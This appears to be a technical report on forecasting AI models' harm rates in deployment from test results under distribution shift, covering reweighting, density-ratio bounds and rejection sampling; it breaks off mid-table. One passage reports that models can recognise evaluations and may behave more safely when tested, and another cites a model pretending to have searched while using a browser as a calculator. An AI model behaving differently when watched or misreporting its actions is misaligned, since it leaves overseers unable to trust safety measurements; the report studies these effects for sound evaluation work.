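# Estimating the risk of harmful outputs when inputs and their conditional risk change

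## Risk estimates and the two ways a distribution can shift

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually runs the model on a set of test inputs and measures the share of outputs that are harmful. Developers and regulators often treat this harm rate as a forecast of the harm rate in real use. The forecast can fail when real use differs from the test, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes (a covariate is a recorded feature of the input). For example, questions about poisons might be more common in real use than in the test, while each one stays as likely to draw a harmful answer. In conditional shift, which many papers call concept shift or Y|X shift, the questions about poisons themselves become more or less likely to draw a harmful answer.

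An evaluator who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct the forecast for covariate shift with a simple calculation. Under conditional shift, the same calculation gives a wrong answer, and the evaluator can't tell from the result that it is wrong. Ai and Ren (2024) observe in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* that most real shifts mix the two kinds, so an evaluator can rarely assume that only covariate shift is present.

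### Terms and notation

Let P be the evaluation distribution, the probability distribution of inputs and outputs in testing, and let Q be the deployment distribution, the corresponding distribution in real use. Both cover more than users' messages. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a harm rate depends on not only the model but also the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these other four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

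The letter x stands for the description of an input, which is whatever the evaluator records about it. This could be a topic label, a topic plus a language, or a long vector of numbers computed from the text. The description nearly always leaves something out. The harm label y equals 1 if the grader judges the output harmful and 0 otherwise. The conditional risk m_P(x) is the probability that y = 1 for an input with description x under P, and m_Q(x) is the same probability under Q. Averaging the conditional risk over all inputs gives the risk, or harm rate:

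R_P = E_P[m_P(x)] and R_Q = E_Q[m_Q(x)],

where E_P and E_Q mean averages over inputs drawn from P and from Q.

The density ratio w(x) is how many times more common input x is in deployment than in evaluation. If a certain kind of input makes up 1% of test inputs and 5% of deployment inputs, its density ratio is 5. The ratio only makes sense under overlap, the condition that every kind of input met in deployment also occurs in evaluation. Without overlap, m_P(x) has no value for some of the inputs that users will send, and the test results can't supply one. In Kaur's example, zero harmful outputs on 520 independent test prompts put R_P below 0.57% with 95% confidence. They put no limit on R_Q without an assumption that links the two distributions, because all the harm may come from inputs that the test almost never samples and users send constantly. A cap on w(x) is one such assumption, and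 the next section works out the limit it puts on R_Q.

Q also needs care, because nobody has observed it before release. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended chat, where a user's next message depends on the model's earlier replies, the interface and the user's own choices. Writing down a probability distribution does not show that future conversations will follow it. Any statement about R_Q therefore depends on a claim about which users and which period Q represents.

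### Splitting the change in risk

The change in risk from testing to deployment is E_Q[m_Q] − E_P[m_P]. To split it, add and subtract E_Q[m_P], the harm rate that would result if deployment inputs arrived but each kind of input kept its test-time danger:

R_Q − R_P = (E_Q[m_P] − E_P[m_P]) + (E_Q[m_Q] − E_Q[m_P]).

An average over Q equals an average over P with each input multiplied by its density ratio, so E_Q[m_P] = E_P[w m_P]. Substituting this gives the identity that the rest of the report uses:

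R_Q − R_P = E_P[(w − 1) m_P] + E_Q[m_Q − m_P].

The term E_P[(w − 1) m_P] is the effect of covariate shift. It is large when the inputs that become more common are also the dangerous ones, and it is zero when w(x) = 1 everywhere. The term E_Q[m_Q − m_P] is the effect of conditional shift, averaged over the inputs that users actually send. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the same split for any measure of a model's error, including the harm label as a special case.

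Reweighting means multiplying each evaluation result by its density ratio before averaging. With n test inputs, the estimate is the sum of w(x_i) y_i divided by n. Its expected value is E_P[w m_P], which equals R_P plus the covariate term. This expected value differs from R_Q by exactly the conditional term.

Reweighting can be simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calibrating benchmark failure rates against the prevalence of each kind of input in real traffic, and reserving the word "probability" for rates calibrated in this way. This is good advice, but if the calibration only changes the weight on each category, the failure rate within each category is still the one measured on the benchmark.

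### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator classifies each request as either ordinary or sensitive. The sensitive share is 1% in evaluation and rises to 5% in deployment.

| Type of request | Share in P | Share in Q | Density ratio w | Harm probability in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.01% |
| Sensitive | 1% | 5% | 5 | 1% |

The evaluation risk is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.02%. Half of it comes from the rare sensitive requests. If only the mix of requests changes, the deployment risk is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%.

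Reweighting recovers this figure from the test results. In 100,000 test requests, the evaluator would expect about 9.9 harmful outputs from ordinary requests and 10 from sensitive ones. Multiplying each number by the density ratio for its type of request gives 9.5 and 50, for a total of 59.5 per 100,000.

Suppose that sensitive requests in deployment are also ten times as dangerous, so that 10% of them lead to harm. The deployment risk becomes 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.51%. The reweighted estimate is still 0.06%, because neither the test results nor the density ratios have changed. It is too low by a factor of more than eight, even though the evaluator applied the correction properly. In the identity, the covariate term contributes 0.04 percentage points and the conditional term 0.45.

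The size of each term depends on which change comes first. Making the sensitive requests more dangerous while keeping the evaluation mix adds 0.09 points, and then changing the mix adds 0.40. The total is the same, but covariate shift now appears to be the main cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a three-term decomposition that compares the two conditional risks on a shared distribution of inputs common in both settings. This suits an analyst who has labelled data from both settings and wants to know why a model got worse. The order in the identity is more useful for forecasting R_Q from test results, because it isolates the error that remains after reweighting.

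### How the conditional risk can change while the model stays fixed

The same model could become ten times as dangerous on the same kind of request without any change to its weights, because m(x) also depends on everything that x omits, on the software around the model, and on the person or program that assigns the label.

A hidden feature is a property of the full input that affects harm but is missing from the description x. Suppose a sensitive request leads to harm 20% of the time if the user puts it in a fictional story, and never otherwise. In evaluation, 5% of sensitive requests use such a story, so their conditional risk is 1%. In deployment, half of them do, and the conditional risk rises to 10%, even though the model responds to each request exactly as before. An adversary who searches for requests that produce harmful outputs will cause this kind of change on purpose, as a later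 section explains.

In principle, the evaluator can fix this by also recording in the description whether a request includes a story. There are then three types of request, each with a stable harm probability, and the conditional shift becomes covariate shift. Sensitive requests with a story make up 0.05% of the evaluation and 2.5% of deployment, so their density ratio is 50, and reweighting now gives the correct 0.51%. Cai and colleagues suggest the same approach for prediction models, where extra features may make the relation between input and outcome stable again. However, the evaluator must know which feature to add, and a finer description also produces larger density ratios and fewer test results per type.

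**Tools and system prompts.** A deployed model runs inside a product, with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that come before the user's message), a set of tools and a sampling pipeline. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked one misbehaviour in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. In a test environment without a browser, the measured rate of that behaviour would be zero. The study's largest forecasting errors came mainly from mismatches between the test environment and production, and less from changes in the conversations.

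Copying the production environment exactly is often impossible. A coding agent's next step may depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. System prompts can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates varied considerably over a single model's deployment, but they warn that system-prompt updates and other adjustments during that time make the comparison less reliable.

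A model may behave differently when its input looks like an evaluation. Williams and colleagues asked a separate instance of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of the model's work came from a test or from real traffic. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

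A model that can spot tests does not necessarily act on that knowledge. There is less evidence on behaviour, but it is worrying. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which inserting or deleting reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work finding that, across models, behaviour is safer when they mention being tested. This second finding is a correlation, but if awareness of being tested does cause safer behaviour, m_P(x) lies below m_Q(x) and the test understates the risk. Disguising tests better may not solve this for the gravest harms. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which models are probably not yet used, so the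 task alone gives a model reason to suspect a test.

**A different grader.** The label y comes from a grader, today usually another language model with written instructions, and a new grader can change m(x) even if every output stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had a single grader model label them under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The measured harm rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Much of this variation came from copyright requests, for which the rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, while the rate for harassment requests did not change. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so we can't determine from the experiment which prompt was right. The results do show that changing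 the grader can change the conditional risk for some values of x and not others.

Williams and colleagues deal with this by freezing their graders before release and using the same ones on production traffic. Freezing removes one source of conditional shift, but a fixed grader can still make different mistakes on different material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders with good validation scores on ordinary data can lose reliability on outputs from adversarial attacks or from other models. Small error rates matter a great deal when harms are rare. If the true rate is 0.01% and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, the measured rate is about 0.11%, and about 90% of the flagged outputs are harmless.

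Opinions about what counts as harmful can also change over time. The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) acknowledged this, and one said that people's expectations of a model depend on how long and how much their community has used it. Only one participant reported updating his benchmark regularly in response to such threats.

### What unlabelled deployment inputs can reveal

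An evaluator can estimate the covariate term from graded test results and a set of deployment inputs from Q, without any graded outputs for those inputs. The term contains only m_P, which is known from the test, and w, which compares the test inputs with the deployment inputs. In the two-type example, the evaluator only needs to count the sensitive requests in each set of inputs.

When inputs are described in more detail, Ai and Ren train a classifier to tell evaluation inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's odds for "deployment" estimate the density ratio w(x). Out of every six sensitive requests in the pooled sample, five come from deployment, so the odds are 5 to 1 and the density ratio is 5. This method doesn't require examining any outputs. Kaur made a cruder comparison of inputs using real data and found that the prompts in two well-known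 safety benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how close they are to real attacks.

The conditional term contains m_Q, which cannot be estimated from inputs alone, however many are collected. For example, sensitive requests in deployment might cause harm 1% of the time or 10% of the time. The test results and deployment inputs would be the same in either case, but R_Q would be 0.06% in the first and 0.51% in the second.

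In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for classifiers. Labelled data from P and unlabelled inputs from Q determine a classifier's accuracy under Q only if a further assumption specifies how labels depend on inputs under Q. As an example, they compare covariate shift with label shift, where the proportion of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Both assumptions can fit the same data and give different answers. In the two-type example, a rise in sensitive requests from 1% to 5% implies a deployment risk of 0.06% under covariate shift and about 8.1% under label shift. Label shift is a strange assumption for harmful outputs, since the request comes before the harm, but that judgement relies on knowing how the system works, not on the data.

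Unlabelled deployment data can be used to estimate a model's error if a suitable assumption holds. Garg and colleagues find the confidence level below which the share of test examples equals the classifier's error rate, then estimate the error in deployment as the share of inputs that fall below the same level. Across image and language datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, although they accept that the method must fail on some shifts. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate a model's error on very different data by assuming only that certain features remain statistically independent of one another in the same way as before. An evaluator of harmful outputs would need a reason to believe that a similar assumption holds for real users, including those trying to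 cause harm. Otherwise someone has to grade a sample of outputs from deployment.

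## Reweighting test results when the density ratio is bounded

This section assumes covariate shift, so m_P(x) and m_Q(x) are equal and m(x) can stand for both. The deployment risk is then R_Q = E_P[w m]. An evaluator who knows something about w can use test results to bound or estimate R_Q. A later section covers bounds that allow conditional shift.

### Two bounds on the deployment risk

Let B be a number that w(x) never exceeds. Since m(x) is never negative, replacing w with B can only raise the average:

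R_Q = E_P[w m] ≤ B E_P[m] = B R_P.

In the two-type request example, B is 5 and R_P is about 0.02%, so R_Q is at most about 0.1%. The true R_Q is 0.06%. It is below the bound because half of the test harm comes from ordinary requests, whose density ratio is slightly below 1. The bound would be exact if all the harm came from inputs with a ratio of 5.

This bound lets us use Kaur's test of 520 harmless outputs to limit the risk in deployment. The test put R_P below 0.57%, so with B = 5 it puts R_Q below 2.9%. With B = 100 the limit is 57%, and once B passes about 174 the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

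A second bound uses the chi-squared divergence of Q from P, which is the variance of the density ratio: χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²]. The average of w over P is always 1, so subtracting the constant R_P from m leaves the covariate term unchanged:

R_Q − R_P = E_P[(w − 1)(m − R_P)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

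|R_Q − R_P| ≤ √(χ² Var_P(m)) ≤ √(χ² R_P(1 − R_P)).

The last step holds because m lies between 0 and 1, so m² ≤ m.

In the example, χ² is about 0.16. With the actual variance of m, the bound is 0.04 percentage points, which equals the true change because w and m are perfectly correlated when there are only two types of request. An evaluator rarely knows the variance of m, though, and the version that needs only R_P gives 0.57 points, about 14 times the true change. This is a serious weakness for rare harms, because this version shrinks with the square root of R_P, while B R_P shrinks in proportion to R_P. Unlike B R_P, the chi-squared bound still works when w has no upper limit, as long as the variance of w is finite. If w is at most B, the divergence is also bounded, since E_P[w²] ≤ B E_P[w] = B and so χ² ≤ B − 1.

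### How many test results reweighting needs

Reweighting gives an estimate of R_Q instead of a ceiling, but it needs more data than direct sampling would. Each term in the estimate is w(x_i) y_i. Because y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and the variance of the average of n independent terms is

(E_P[w² y] − R_Q²)/n ≤ B E_P[w y]/n = B R_Q/n.

If the evaluator could grade n outputs from deployment, the variance would be R_Q(1 − R_Q)/n. So for rare harms, reweighting needs at most about B times as many samples to achieve the same variance.

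In the request example, estimating R_Q with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 730,000 evaluation samples, compared with about 168,000 from deployment. The deployment sample would contain about 100 harmful outputs. The evaluation sample would contain about 145, but half of them come from ordinary requests and have little weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the other 73, each of which has a weight of five.

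A better choice of test inputs reduces the number of samples needed. If a third of the test requests were sensitive, the density ratios would be 0.15 for sensitive requests and about 1.4 for ordinary ones, and about 59,000 samples would be enough. That is fewer than the evaluator would need from deployment, because sensitive requests, where harm is more likely, make up a larger share of the test. Importance sampling, the general technique behind reweighting, began around 1950 as a way to reduce the number of samples needed in random simulations.

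Practitioners often summarise the loss from uneven weights as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that it approaches n/(1 + χ²) in large samples. This gives about 630,000 for the 730,000 evaluation samples, which is far too high for estimating harm, where they are only as informative as 168,000 deployment samples. The formula depends only on the weights, not on where the harm occurs.

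#### The exponential of the KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is L = E_Q[log w], the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that a sample of about exp(L) is both necessary and sufficient when log w stays close to its average under Q. If n = exp(L + t), the expected absolute error of the reweighted estimate is at most

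√R_Q × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_Q(log w > L + t/2)).

Conversely, if n = exp(L − t) for a large t, reweighting fails even at estimating the constant 1, because the weights in the sample will probably average well below 1. The required sample therefore grows exponentially with the divergence, from about 22,000 at a divergence of 10 to about 485 million at 20.

When R_Q is tiny, an estimate with a small absolute error can still have a large relative error. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace Q with Q restricted to the event, and L becomes log(1/R_Q) plus the average of log w over harmful deployment outputs. The estimates begin to work at around exp(L) samples, which is about 6,500 in the request example, compared with about 1,700 for direct sampling from deployment. A 10% standard error takes about a hundred times as many samples.

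The required sample size can become very large when the description has many features. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 1% of evaluation inputs and 5% of deployment inputs. Agapiou and colleagues show that 1 + χ² multiplies across independent features, so it is about 1.16 for each feature and about 3.2 million for all 100. KL divergence adds across features instead, to about 4.1. Its exponential is only about 62, although log w varies enough here to change that figure by a factor of about 40 in either direction.

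Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance often greatly overstates the sample size that importance sampling needs. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, agrees that requiring a small mean squared error is too strict, since this error can be infinite even when the estimate is almost always good. An evaluator of rare harms should still be wary of the smaller sample size, because the harm may occur on the inputs with the largest weights.

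#### Why the estimated standard error can mislead

Suppose the evaluator in the request example runs only 5,000 tests. The chance that none of them produces a harmful output is 37%, and in that case the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this problem. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance, however far apart P and Q are. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, so the result is mainly conceptual. In a practical example, they reweighted the results of 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at sample sizes up to a million and was a misleading guide to the true error.

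They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if this share is below a threshold such as 1%. They also show that the check can fail when a single input is very rare in evaluation but makes up half of deployment. A moderate sample will probably miss that input, and all the observed weights will look equal. A dangerous type of request that testers rarely tried would have the same effect.

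### Exact bounds by rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids the misleading standard error by turning the evaluation sample into a smaller sample from Q. For each test result, the evaluator draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the result only if the number is at most w(x)/B. The probability that a test input belongs to a set A and is kept is E_P[w 1_A]/B = Q(A)/B, where 1_A equals 1 for inputs in A and 0 for the rest. The overall probability of being kept is 1/B, so a kept input belongs to A with probability Q(A). The kept inputs therefore follow the deployment distribution, and under covariate shift their harm labels do too.

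If N results survive and K of them are harmful, K has a binomial distribution with N trials and probability R_Q. The evaluator can then bound R_Q from above with the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact bound for binomial data. At 95% confidence, this limit is the largest r for which N trials with harm probability r would produce K or fewer harmful outputs at least 5% of the time. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) proves that the limit remains valid even though N is random, because for any given N the survivors are independent draws from Q.

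With 100,000 tests in the request example, the evaluator keeps all 1,000 sensitive requests and about 19% of the ordinary ones. That leaves about 20,000 results, of which 5% are sensitive, as in deployment. About 12 of these results would be harmful, which gives an upper limit on R_Q of about 0.097%. A cruder method, multiplying an upper limit on R_P by 5, gives about 0.145%. If the tests produce no harmful outputs, both methods give a limit of roughly 3B/n, so it would take about 15,000 tests to show that R_Q is below 0.1%.

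#### Methods that keep all the data

Rejection sampling throws away 80% of the results when B is 5 and 99% when B is 100. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) keeps every result and weights its loss instead. A loss is any score of how bad an outcome is, such as the harm label. To get a guarantee at a fixed sample size, the paper uses a test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, one result at a time, that the risk is below a level α. If the risk is above α, the bets lose money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. So if the gambler reaches 20 units, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than α.

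The paper tests this on a fraud-detection dataset, divided by customers' credit risk in a way that guaranteed pure covariate shift. The aim was to keep the false positive rate below 5%. Ignoring the shift produced about twice that rate for high-risk customers. Weighting and rejection sampling both stayed within the limit in nearly all cases, with one overshoot of about 0.25 percentage points that the paper attributes to errors in the estimated weights. Weighting consistently missed less fraud than rejection sampling.

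A second experiment used six styles of image, such as sketches and photographs, and aimed to keep an error rate below 10%. The methods met the target for only two of the six, which Almeida and colleagues take as a sign that covariate shift did not hold. They warn that using the data more efficiently can make such violations worse, since it leaves less accidental safety margin. Both experiments concern error rates of 5% or 10%, so they provide little evidence about which method is better for harms that occur once in thousands of outputs.

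More recent work extends these guarantees to other settings, where their strength still depends on the density ratio. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound with an error term proportional to the cap on the weights. Cutting off large weights reduces the estimate's variability but generally biases it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) is mainly about guarantees that hold under repeated checks as data arrive. Its covariate-shift theorem gives a guarantee for a fixed sample size, which holds for all sample sizes at once if a parameter of the method does not depend on the sample size. Having the guarantee for all sample sizes matters if an evaluator might keep adding tests until the result looks acceptable.

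#### An application to a chatbot

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, bounded the toxicity of a language model's responses to hostile users. They had 40,000 scored examples from a general dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, plus 38,961 unscored queries that human testers had written to provoke harmful answers. They estimated the density ratios with a classifier, applied rejection sampling to the scored examples, and widened the bound to allow for uncertainty in the ratios.

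After correction for the shift, the upper bound on the median toxicity score was 0.0154. The median on a separate test set of hostile queries was 0.00083, so the corrected bound held, but it was more than 18 times that median. A bound that ignored the shift was slightly too low, at 0.00078. The median also does not capture rare harms, since it can be close to zero even if 40% of the responses are highly toxic.

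### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

All of these methods need w, and in practice the evaluator has to estimate it. With equal samples of evaluation and deployment inputs, the odds from a classifier like Ai and Ren's estimate w(x) directly. With unequal samples, the evaluator has to rescale the odds. Let c(x) be the probability that an input with description x came from deployment, when the pooled data contain n_P evaluation inputs and n_Q deployment inputs. By Bayes' theorem, the odds c/(1 − c) equal w(x) n_Q/n_P, so

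w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

With 100,000 evaluation inputs and 10,000 deployment inputs, the pool in the request example contains 1,000 sensitive requests from evaluation and 500 from deployment. The odds that a sensitive request came from deployment are therefore 0.5. Multiplying by 10, the ratio of evaluation inputs to deployment inputs, gives the correct density ratio of 5.

The classifier has to give accurate probabilities, not just rank inputs well. Errors matter most where c is close to 1. With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.99 implies a density ratio of 99, while 0.995 implies 199. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) points out that estimating the two densities separately and dividing them also magnifies errors, which is why many methods estimate the ratio directly.

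Let ŵ be the estimated ratio, fitted on separate data. The reweighted estimate then has an expected value of E_P[ŵ m], and its bias is E_P[(ŵ − w) m]. Since m lies between 0 and 1,

|bias| ≤ E_P|ŵ − w|.

This guarantee is useful when harm is common but very loose when harm is rare. Suppose the evaluator believes that 4% of deployment requests are sensitive, when the true share is 5%. The average error in w is 0.02, so the guarantee allows a bias of 2 percentage points, more than 30 times R_Q. The actual bias is about 0.01 points, which is still a sixth of R_Q. A bound on the relative error is more helpful here. If ŵ is within 20% of w for every input, the expected estimate is within 20% of R_Q.

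More data reduces the bias slowly. Kato and colleagues note that errors in the ratio typically shrink more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, the usual rate for an average, so they can dominate the final error even in large samples. Their remedy, which they develop for fitting regression models, is to predict the outcome as well. For a harm rate, the evaluator would fit a model m̂(x) of the conditional risk, average it over the deployment inputs, and correct it with the test results:

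estimate = average of m̂(x) over deployment inputs + average of ŵ(x)(y − m̂(x)) over test results.

The bias is now E_P[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂)], so it disappears if either ŵ or m̂ is correct. Suppose the evaluator who put the sensitive share at 4% also estimates the risk of sensitive requests as 0.8% instead of 1%, but gets the risk of ordinary requests right. The bias then falls from 0.01 percentage points to 0.002. But learning m̂ for a rare harm requires examples of that harm, which the evaluator lacks.

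The evaluator can also carry the uncertainty in w through to the final bound. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) describes how to do this when each ratio lies within a confidence interval, by choosing the setting for which the guarantee holds for any true ratios in those intervals. With a few categories, the evaluator can build the intervals from the counts. This is harder with continuous descriptions, because the existing method sorts inputs into bins and needs a smoothness constant, and Almeida and colleagues found no guidance on choosing the bins or the constant. They instead assumed that their estimated weights were accurate and used the largest one as B. Their results became steadily more cautious as they raised B to as much as three times that value.

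### When a bound on the ratio is believable

The largest weight in a sample is weak evidence for a cap, because inputs with the largest ratios are rare in the evaluation data. An evaluator can check a proposed cap B using a classifier that separates tests from real traffic. If w ≤ B everywhere, then Q(A) ≤ B P(A) for every set of inputs A, so B must be at least Q(A)/P(A) when A is the set of inputs the classifier labels as real traffic.

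Williams and colleagues used one such classifier, a GPT-5.2 judge, which labeled about 94.6% of production conversations as real traffic but at most 1.1% of traditional test records. The ratio of these shares is 86, so B must be at least about 86 for inputs described in as much detail as the judge received. At that value, Kaur's 520 harmless outputs only show that R_Q is below about 49%. B might be much smaller for a coarser description, such as the topic alone, but the details that let the judge recognize the tests would then become hidden features.

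*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that a cap on the density ratio becomes more demanding as descriptions include more features. The paper studies comparisons between treated and untreated people, where researchers often assume strict overlap, which means that the probability of treatment stays between η and 1 − η for every description, for some fixed η above zero. This assumption is equivalent to an upper and a lower limit on the density ratio. It implies that no classifier can tell the two groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η, however many features it uses.

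The bound w ≤ B also limits how much feature means can differ between evaluation and deployment. If p features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1 in evaluation, the argument behind the chi-squared bound shows that the absolute difference between a feature's two means, averaged over the features, is at most √((B − 1)/p). With B = 5, that is 0.2 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.02 for 10,000. So assuming a fixed B for inputs with very many such features amounts to assuming that the typical feature has almost the same mean in deployment as in evaluation.

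The limit can stay large if the features are strongly correlated, for example because a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. Without such correlation, small differences multiply. If 100 independent features each rise in frequency from 1% to 5%, an input with all 100 has a density ratio of 5^100.

Even a single feature can rule out a cap. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, with a mean of 0 in evaluation and μ in deployment. The density ratio is

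w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2),

which grows without limit as x increases, for any positive μ. No finite B exists, and R_Q ≤ B R_P says nothing. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that for normally distributed features, strict overlap forces the two distributions to be identical.

Reweighting can still work in this case, since the variance of w is finite, at exp(μ²) − 1. But that variance is hard to measure. Sanz-Alonso estimated it from 100 million simulated draws and, for μ = 3.5, calculated that about 10,000 samples were needed. Putting the exact variance into the same formula gives about 170,000. The average of w² depends mostly on values of x near 7, which 100 million draws from the evaluation distribution are unlikely to include.

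A cap on w is most convincing when it follows from the design of the test. If a fifth of the test inputs are a random sample of deployment inputs, w cannot exceed 5, whatever the other inputs are. Before release, the evaluator can only sample traffic from an earlier model, so the cap holds only if the new model's users behave in the same way. A limit on an attacker's resources can also justify a cap, as a later section explains. The next section covers bounded substitutes for w.

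Shortening the description of the input also helps. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the density ratio on a learned summary of the input. If the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, the error in the ratio depends on the length of the summary rather than that of the original description. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants compared. For harmful outputs, it is hard to verify that the summary keeps everything relevant, and a summary that left out the fictional stories would bring back the conditional shift.

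## The relative density ratio and the price of bounded weights

Reweighting is unreliable when a few inputs have very large density ratios, and more data doesn't always help. For example, if x is normally distributed with the same mean in evaluation and deployment, but its variance is at least twice as large in deployment, then the variance of w is infinite. Reinforcement learning researchers have the same problem when they reweight data from one policy to assess another. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that the variance can be infinite even for simple policies, and that most theoretical work on these methods makes the strong assumption that it is uniformly bounded.

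In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) proposed a weight that cannot grow without limit. They divide the deployment density by a mixture of the two densities instead of by the evaluation density alone. If p and q are the densities of P and Q, and a is a number between 0 and 1, the relative density ratio is

r_a(x) = q(x)/(a q(x) + (1 − a) p(x)) = w(x)/(a w(x) + 1 − a).

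The denominator is at least a q(x), so r_a never exceeds 1/a. The ratio r_a equals w at a = 0, and it equals 1 at a = 1 for every input that occurs in deployment. In the request example with a = 0.5, r_a is 1.67 for a sensitive request, compared with w = 5, and 0.98 for an ordinary request, compared with w = 0.96.

Notation varies between papers. Yamada and colleagues write p for the distribution called Q here and p′ for P. In their covariate-shift experiments they also swap a and 1 − a, so a = 1 gives plain w. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise uses the parameter for the share of the original data. Some writers say "relative density ratio" when they mean plain w, which has no such ceiling.

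### What the ceiling says about w

The relative ratio r_a is at most 1/a for every pair of distributions, so this ceiling doesn't indicate how large w is. With a = 0.5, a density ratio w of 86 becomes a relative ratio of 1.977, and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 1.998. An input that never occurs in evaluation gets exactly 2, so the ceiling holds even when the two distributions share no inputs.

The ceiling doesn't give a useful limit on R_Q either. It implies that R_Q is at most 1/a times the risk on the mixture, but this is true of any mixture that draws a share a of its inputs from deployment.

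A bound strictly below 1/a is more informative. Solving the definition for w gives

w = (1 − a) r_a/(1 − a r_a),

which increases with r_a. So if r_a never exceeds some C below 1/a, then

w ≤ C(1 − a)/(1 − aC).

With a = 0.5 and C = 5/3, this gives the cap of 5 in the request example. But the cap on w rises steeply as C approaches the ceiling, reaching 19 at C = 1.9 and 199 at C = 1.99. The evaluator therefore has to know the maximum of r_a very precisely, and the largest r_a in a sample is as unreliable an estimate of that maximum as the largest sampled w is of the maximum of w.

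### Weighting evaluation results alone

If an evaluator who has only test results replaces w with r_a, this introduces a bias into the estimated harm rate. However, Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara (2021) write in *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* that the relative ratio can replace the ordinary one in several applications, including adapting a model to covariate shift.

The estimate now has an expected value of E_P[r_a m]. Multiplying r_a by the mixture density gives q, so an average of m over Q equals an average of r_a m over the mixture:

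R_Q = a E_Q[r_a m] + (1 − a) E_P[r_a m].

Subtracting E_P[r_a m] from both sides gives the amount by which the estimate falls short:

R_Q − E_P[r_a m] = a(E_Q[r_a m] − E_P[r_a m]).

In the request example with a = 0.5, E_Q[r_a m] is about 0.093% and the estimate, E_P[r_a m], is about 0.026%. The true deployment risk is 0.060%, so the estimate is too low by half the difference between those two values, or about 0.033 percentage points. It is barely above the raw test rate of 0.020%, and dividing by the average weight, a common adjustment, raises it only to 0.027%.

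The relative ratio always lies between w and 1, so it gives too little weight to inputs that become more common in deployment and too much to inputs that become rarer. If the harm is mostly in the first group, the estimate is too low, and running more tests won't correct it.

Two other methods shrink large weights. Truncation replaces any weight w above a threshold D with D. Flattening raises w to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of all three methods on the request example, with standard errors in percentage points.

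| Weight | Weight on a sensitive request | Expected estimate of R_Q | Standard error with 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.020% | 0.004 |
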